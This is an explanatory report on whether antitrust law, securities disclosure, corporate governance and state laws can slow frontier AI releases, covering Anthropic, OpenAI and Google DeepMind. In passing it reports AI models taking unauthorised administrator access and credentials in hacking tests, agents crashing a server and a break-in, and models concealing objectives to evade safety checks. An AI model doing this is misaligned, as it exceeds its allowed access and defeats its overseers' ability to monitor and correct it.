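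Amodei went further in his September essay, where he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though not to stop training. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement the same day.

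Six days later, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which would make the subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explained that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies controlled its safety.

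Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But they normally condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause by AI developers could look like such a deal. Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

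Felstead thinks that the companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself to pause, because there is no agreement, and much more if they sign a formal pact. An arrangement more defensible than a pact would have each company contract separately with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger pauses. But the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

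Legal risk can therefore keep companies racing when all of them would rather stop. Suppose Larkfield and Northmere each expect to pay 3 in legal costs if they agree to wait. Waiting together is then worth −3 to each, which is better than the −4 from racing. If the expected cost is 5, waiting is worth −5 and they are better off racing. Antitrust penalties can be large, since losing defendants may have to pay three times the damages.

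Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Some senators had meanwhile sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies' private requests may have gone further than Amodei's public one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

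Opponents suspect that the companies want to protect their profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. But the two requests are consistent. A company stuck in Larkfield's position could escape through either a binding rule or an enforceable agreement, so it would reasonably ask for both options. A would-be cartel would also ask for the exemption, so the exemption's scope matters. An exemption limited to sharing safety test results would leave companies little room to collude, far less than one that let them agree on release dates.

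In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether existing law leaves room for competitors to cooperate on AI safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that the Justice Department and the FTC were already updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but they would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, and the plaintiffs who sued in September were private.

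Antitrust law helps explain why the companies have no formal pact, but not how fast each one moves, because any of them can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. The companies did not jointly pause after the September calls, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that month.

Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. The antitrust problem would then largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June, he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon.

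## Do warnings to investors slow a company down?

American securities law already requires AI companies to describe their dangers in writing, and a bad description can cost them billions. These descriptions appear mainly in the prospectus a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales. Anthropic published the first version of its prospectus on 26 October 2026, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Less than a month later, it completed the largest share offering on record.

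### Why a prospectus lists risks

Anthropic's risk reports discuss how likely its models are to harm people, while a company's prospectus has to discuss harm to the people who buy its shares. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to describe the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect, so a small chance of a catastrophe can be material.

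But only the effect on the investor counts. Someone who pays $83 for a share can lose at most $83 on it, whether the company goes bankrupt or causes a global catastrophe. Harm to everyone else matters only if it leads to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers for the company. Anthropic's warning that it may fail to put safety measures in place fast enough therefore ends with the words "could adversely affect our business", as quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

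The SEC does not decide whether a product is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. SEC staff can ask a company to describe a risk more clearly, but a company that fully describes a terrible risk may go ahead with the offering.

Buyers can enforce the rules by suing under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the filing misstated a material fact or left out one that the company had to include. They need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the issuing company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable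 care.

Suppose Larkfield sells 100 million shares at $50 without mentioning that thieves have copied its best model. When the theft becomes public, the price falls to $35, and the buyers sue for $15 a share, or $1.5 billion. Larkfield can reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a slump in the whole market. It would owe nothing under Section 11 if it had described the theft accurately. A company can therefore avoid liability for a known danger either by removing it before the sale or by disclosing it, and disclosure is nearly always cheaper.

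Warnings also protect a company from lawsuits over its forecasts. In *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected claims by people who had bought bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino. The partnership behind the casino had said it believed the business would earn enough to pay its debts, but it had also explained in detail why it might not. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives similar protection to forecasts that come with meaningful cautionary language, but not to those made in an initial public offering. For its prospectus, Anthropic could therefore rely only on the older, judge-made doctrine. Now that its shares trade, its later forecasts can qualify under the Act, so the same warnings will give it more legal protection.

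Neither protection lets a company present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook warned investors in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained some. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue over that warning. It had allowed a similar claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, two years earlier. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without a ruling. Other courts have been more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a federal appeals court in Ohio reasoned that investors don't read a warning about the future as a statement about the present. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so it had good reason to plan for the stricter rule.

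### What Anthropic told investors

Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges concern about existential risk even "within our organization". The company is more specific about the risks of using its own models, which write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. METR,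 an outside organization, had already expressed a similar doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic also concedes that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills pairs this with the company's admission that its success depends largely on building the best models. A cautious reader could take both statements as a forecast that Anthropic will sometimes be tempted to release a model before its safeguards are ready.

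Some of the disclosures describe past events, such as the unauthorised access that Anthropic's models gained to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. The company says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks. Careful readers learned little from the disclosure because Anthropic had already made the unauthorised access public. But a prospectus that warned only that such things "could" happen would have invited a lawsuit like the one Facebook faced.

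The same pressure may explain how Anthropic handled its threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing of 2 November added a statement that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met it. Its risk reports are due only every few months, while Section 11 requires the prospectus to be accurate when the SEC clears the shares for sale. Outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers prompted the finding, but the offering gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle the question in early November. The duty to investors may therefore have led to the finding sooner than the safety framework would have.

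Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the warnings are too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and plays down the danger. He has a point about probability, which is half of the test in *Basic*. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. "Could pose" an existential risk accurately describes a chance that size, but it would describe a chance of one in a million just as accurately.

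SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a rough comparison. When it sold shares to the public in June 2026, risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus. The smaller proportion may reflect less candour about AI, or only a different business, since most of SpaceX's history is in rockets and satellites. A prospectus from OpenAI would be easier to compare with Anthropic's. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms Cooley and Wachtell as working on one in September. The Hugging Face break-in will probably be the hardest risk for them to draft, because it has already happened and OpenAI can hardly present it as hypothetical.

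### Computing bills, insurance and the cost of waiting

Anthropic also tells investors about obligations that make slowing down expensive. By 2 November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Rijo says these extend over the next two decades. Mills notes that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Over 20 years, the total averages about $45 billion a year, or a little over $5 billion every six weeks, though the actual payments will not be even. If Anthropic postpones a training run, the chips can serve customers in the meantime, but a pause that also reduced sales would be much harder to afford. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and still had an operating loss of $567 million.

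Insurance might have slowed deployment. An insurer that covered AI catastrophes would want to know how good a developer's safeguards were, and could charge more or refuse cover if the company released a model too early. But Anthropic warns that this cover may not exist, because "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident.

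Without insurance, the company can pay for damage only with what it has. Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most 1 per cent of $1.4 trillion, or $14 billion. The other $86 billion falls on people who may never have owned a share. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it means that even perfectly informed investors would want less caution than the public should. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that clear disclosure lets people decide whether to participate by investing, but the people who would bear most of the damage make no such decision.

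Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. In his reading, the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), which described the planned prospectus a month before its publication, likewise highlighted the need to keep releasing models and the uncertain returns on safety spending.

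By the day trading began, however, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company said it had put off pre-training a new model to protect the model's weights from theft. This is probably the delay Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic listed it as an example of how safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and hurt its revenue. Mowshowitz was therefore too pessimistic about whether the company would ever wait alone, since it did so at least for a few weeks.

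A warning of this kind gives a company some freedom to delay a release. If Larkfield promises rapid growth and then holds back a model for three months, its shareholders may claim that it misled them. They have a much weaker case if it told them beforehand that it might sacrifice revenue for safety. Anthropic also tells investors that its directors must weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

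### How investors responded

Investors had the chance to read the warnings and still bought the shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the first trades on 19 November, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the closing price as just over $97.

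The buyers may have believed the existential warnings and still bought the shares, because money would be useless to them after human extinction and refusing to buy would not protect them. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent has no reason to insist on paying only $90, because the $10 saved would be worthless after extinction too. A share price can reflect the risk of lawsuits, thefts and smaller disasters, but it hardly reflects the risk of extinction.

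The market's reaction to the training delay is also hard to interpret. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent at the open on 30 November. They were up 11 per cent in the afternoon, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026). They closed at $106.45, a rise of 15.9 per cent that added $190 billion to the company's value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), an article for the Korean news site iNews24. The article also reported the view that the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic.

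Financial economists estimate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the return they would have expected without it from the actual return. They base the expected return on how the share normally moves with the market, usually over several months. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45 per cent that day and Alphabet rose 7.4 per cent, so investors were buying AI shares in general. But Anthropic's shares were on their seventh day of trading, which was too early to estimate how strongly they normally followed other AI shares.

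The shares had also gained 10.98 per cent on the previous trading day, before Amodei published anything, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). They had fallen below the $83 offer price earlier that week, and some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. Because the shares could rise 11 per cent without a delay, the 16 per cent rise is weak evidence that the delay caused it.

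On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had discovered weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, news that may have impressed investors more than the six-week delay. Amodei's essay also combined the delay with proposals for new laws. Attentive investors may already have known about the delay, because they could have read about it in the prospectus eleven days earlier. Share prices respond to surprises, so if some investors had feared a six-month pause, they might have bought shares in relief that it was only six weeks.

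Even a clean result might show only that investors tolerate a short delay by a company that had just released two new models. They could still punish a delay that let a rival overtake the company. A convincing test would need many delays, announced by several listed developers on days with little other news, and there have been far too few. AI shares rose on the day of the 26 October filing, according to Reuters' *Wall St looks for best day in month* (2026), but the prospectus contained news of rapid revenue growth as well as the warnings, so the rise doesn't show how investors reacted to the warnings.

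### A shield or a record?

A sceptic would say the 93 pages exist to protect Anthropic. Each specific warning makes it harder for an investor to claim later that the company hid the danger, and adding another paragraph takes a lawyer a few hours. None of the warnings requires the company to delay anything. This view also explains why the list puts human extinction alongside the risk of losing key staff. A lawyer drafting risk factors tries to include every risk and doesn't have to rank them by how much they matter to the world.

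On the other view, the warnings create a record that can be used against the company, since American rules of evidence generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. After an accident, Anthropic could not easily argue that nobody foresaw that a model in internal use might misbehave. Shareholders might also be able to use the record against Anthropic's directors, because it is a Delaware company, and Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who in bad faith ignore warnings about a central risk. After two Boeing crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware court in 2021 let such a claim proceed against the company's directors over how they had overseen aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

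That case also shows that this kind of accountability comes late. It requires a court, surviving plaintiffs and a harm small enough to compensate. A general statement that AI could threaten humanity would do little to help plaintiffs, because they would have to connect the accident to a particular failure. More specific admissions create a greater legal risk for the company. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that its models' autonomous work could outpace human reviewers' ability to monitor it. If an unmonitored agent later causes damage, plaintiffs will be quick to quote that warning.

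A company's statements to investors could in principle affect a release beforehand. If Larkfield tells investors that outside testers examine every model before launch, launching a model without that testing would make the statement false. Its lawyers would have a reason to object, and would probably tell the managers to wait or to correct the statement publicly. Companies know this, so they prefer to tell investors what they "may" or "aim to" do. Investors are also unlikely to demand firmer promises. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to look for disclosures about safety incidents and testing, but also to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

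The sceptics better explain why the warnings are there, though the other side is right that some of them could prove costly after an accident. The sceptics' point matters more for the timing of releases. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has postponed a model because of what it told investors. It disclosed its training delay to them as a cost of doing business.

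## Who inside a company can stop a release?

Executives, directors and a few outsiders with special rights can hold back a model. To do so, they have to hear about the release in time, have the authority to refuse it and keep their positions long enough to prevent the refusal from being reversed. OpenAI's directors had plenty of authority in 2023, but most lost their seats within days of using it. People who buy Anthropic's shares can't force the company to delay or hurry a release, because together they never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the votes, however many shares they own.

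### OpenAI's board crisis of 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered to hire anyone who left, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to go, according to Fortune (2026). The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

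The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay. A future board that wants to stop a release would face the same difficulty if employees and investors sided with the chief executive. Employees might be more willing to support a board that showed them a failed safety test. The directors in 2023 gave the staff very little explanation, and they were not trying to stop a release. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

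The old board also struggled to get information. A board can punish a chief executive after a launch, but it can't stop a launch it doesn't know about in advance. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct.

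### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore delay a profitable launch for the public's sake, but Delaware law rarely requires them to, because it accepts almost any balance struck by informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

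The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to ensure that the directors take this balance seriously. Its single Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Four of the five trustees' seats were filled in October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

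*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees of Anthropic's trust have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a model launch, they would normally have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them, and the board would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The exception is a rule in Anthropic's safety framework that requires the trust's consent when a risk report relies largely on rivals posing similar risks anyway. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is probably too strong for a model launch.

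The trust's directors have not always been a majority of the sitting board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October, four of them for the trust to fill, but one of those four had been empty since May. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie. If the three had wanted to delay a model and the others had not, Amodei could have decided the matter himself. The prospectus promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" board members, so an empty seat doesn't break the promise.

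The trustees and directors may also hear about a release too late to stop it. Under the safety framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards with the board and the trust before going ahead. Now they ordinarily inform the board after deciding. This change may matter more for stopping a launch than the share structure does. The trust still gets advance notice of certain major actions. Loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example and presumes the notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors.

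The founders hold most of the other votes. Their jointly owned company has the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same way as the public's. The share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The share doesn't give the founders a vote on launches, but they hardly need one, because Amodei runs the company and his sister Daniela, the president, chairs the board.

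Before the share offering, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which Anthropic says can vote only on certain limited matters. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) had described the planned shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

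The founders therefore can't end the trust's control alone, but this protection depends on employees being willing to defy them. OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board. Many of Anthropic's early staff joined because they worried about AI, so they might choose differently, but the company now has more than 5,000 employees. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing former employees and others familiar with the company, that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

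Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply much of its computing, so they could put pressure on a board that blocked the release of a valuable model. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but it had influence because it supplied OpenAI's computing and offered jobs to its staff.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it on terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence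 (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper than Anthropic's, which requires directors to balance profit against safety.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is below every threshold in the company's framework. The committee doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a rule. Management briefs it on safety tests before major releases, according to The Decoder, which listed four members in 2024. One was Adam D'Angelo. He was among the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, and the only one of them to keep his seat. The chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

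The two boards have almost the same members, which is the arrangement's weak point. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026 and found that Kolter was still the only director who served on the foundation's board alone. OpenAI was required to have at least two such directors within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and it had about a month left to appoint the second.

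The foundation's board gave the committee its powers and could take them away. Nearly all of the company's directors, including Altman, also sit on that board, so they could try to remove those powers if they objected to the committee halting a model. The board would have to notify California's attorney general in advance, and the state could go to court if OpenAI broke the agreement. This makes it difficult to change the committee's powers quietly, but a lawsuit would take far longer than releasing a model.

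The committee is also made up of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which makes the remark less damning, but it still suggests that the committee relies on the company for information.

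The events before the Hugging Face break-in show that staff, rather than such a committee, can make important safety decisions. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The staff on duty had the information and could have stopped the tests within minutes. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee. Its power to halt a release did not cover these tests because they were internal. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which may cover such tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

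### Google DeepMind and its parent company

Google DeepMind has no outside trustees and no foundation above it. Its internal governance body can block a broad release by refusing to approve the safety case, but the body's members work for Google, and Google's executives can replace them. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, oversees those executives. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each.

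After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, partly so that a single corporation would not control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can still decide to delay a model, but if his superiors at Google disagree, he has no independent body to appeal to.

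| Who | What they learn | Can they act before release? | Who can overrule or remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Test results and internal reports | Yes, they decide | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Ordinarily told after the decision | Only if it hears in time | The trust, for a majority of seats; the founders, for the rest |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk reports; advance notice of some major actions | Mostly through the directors it elects | Founders and employees together |
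| OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety staff | Test results and recommendations | Yes, they decide | The safety committee; the company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings before major releases | Yes | The foundation's board, after notice to California |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Mostly what its members learn as company directors | Through the committee, or by replacing company directors | Courts, if an attorney general sues |
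| Google DeepMind's governance body | Safety cases | Yes, at critical capability levels | Google's executives |

### Has anyone used this power?

OpenAI's committee has delayed releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. His testimony is the best public evidence that a body above a frontier developer's management has held back a release, because he was under oath and was describing the committee's own actions rather than defending a product.

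The evidence is still thin. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee acted. One possible case is the open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to release in mid-July 2025. Altman postponed it for more safety tests, and it came out on 5 August, about three weeks late, but nobody has publicly connected that delay to the committee. Kolter, who chairs the committee, said that the company had not pushed back. That may mean its executives respect the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that did little harm to the business. A request to hold a finished model for six months while a rival launched would be a much harder test of the committee's power.

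There is no public case of Anthropic's trust or board, or Google DeepMind's governance body, blocking or delaying a model against management's wishes. Anthropic's executives announced the company's 2026 delays as their own decisions. OpenAI has not disclosed what part, if any, its committee played in that year's training pauses or in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

A lack of public vetoes doesn't prove that these bodies are powerless. Executives who expect the board to object may postpone a model before anyone asks them to, and then neither side has a reason to mention it. Or executives may have learned that the board never objects. Outsiders would need minutes or internal messages to tell which is true, and they often can't see even the basic rules. When loops wrote in October, neither the agreement governing Anthropic's trust nor a separate agreement that may restrict how the trust votes was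 public.

### Staff who object or leave

Employees often know about a problem before any director does. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and pass their reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly report could easily come too late, since OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after confirming that its hacking abilities were Critical. Engineers in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

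Companies have also discouraged staff from speaking out after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, reports that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce the clauses.

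Resignations attract attention, but none is publicly known to have delayed a release. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made headlines around the world, but the company's November releases went ahead. Someone who resigns also loses access to the evidence and can no longer take part in internal debates, so a company may find it easier to go ahead once its strongest critics have left.

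The most consequential departures over safety probably sped up the race between AI developers, because the people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which became one of its closest competitors. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

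Employees have more power when they act together and stay. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to quit over the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, and got it overturned within four days. A similar threat could presumably stop a launch, but there is no public record of employees at a frontier developer trying this.

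## Can disclosure laws delay a release?

Directors, trustees and staff can decide not to use their power over a release, but a company can't exempt itself from a law. A law could delay a release by requiring the developer to publish information about the model, requiring the developer to follow its own published safety rules, or letting a public authority block the model.

Suppose Larkfield's model is ready on 1 June, but its staff won't finish the safety report until 15 June. If the law requires the report by the release date, Larkfield has to delay the release by two weeks or finish the report sooner. Suppose its framework also promises a filter that won't be ready until 1 July. A law that requires Larkfield to follow its framework would then delay the release by a month. Larkfield could have avoided that delay by not promising the filter. If a regulator can block the release, Larkfield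 has to convince the regulator that the model is safe enough, even if its framework promises very little.

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. None of the three laws lets officials stop a release because the model is too dangerous, although the European Union's AI Act does.

### What the three states require

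California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires these companies to describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of internal use (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

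Some of the late disclosures of 2025 would violate this duty. A company that released a covered model three weeks before publishing its model card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law. If its staff needed those three weeks to finish the card, the company would have to delay the launch, but they would more likely start writing earlier. The law requires only summaries of the assessments in the company's own framework, and it sets no test that a model must pass.

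SB 53 does less about internal use. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company can give a model to its entire staff without publishing a transparency report. The company must send the state confidential summaries of the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a plain reading, Larkfield could drop its promise of a filter on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. The law bans materially misleading statements about compliance, so Larkfield couldn't lie about the change in the meantime, but the public might not learn of it until after the launch.

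Some serious incidents may also fall outside the reporting rules. Companies normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, so it would probably qualify only under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, has no injury requirement in its definitions, so any loss of control would count.

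New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law but is stricter in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They also need approval from a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on internal use on any schedule other than every three months.

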